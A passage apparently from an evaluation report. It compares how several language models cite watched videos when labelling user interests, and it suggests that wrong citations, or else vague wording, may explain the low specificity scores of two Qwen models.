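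Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the two Qwen models with low specificity, would be good candidates for the full check. Among their interests that failed the groundedness check, about 22% cited too many videos that the user had skipped or disliked, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A skipped video can still match its label, so this doesn't prove that the citations were irrelevant. But it makes wrong citations a plausible alternative to vague wording as the explanation for the two models' low scores, and a few hundred pools would be enough to find out which it was.
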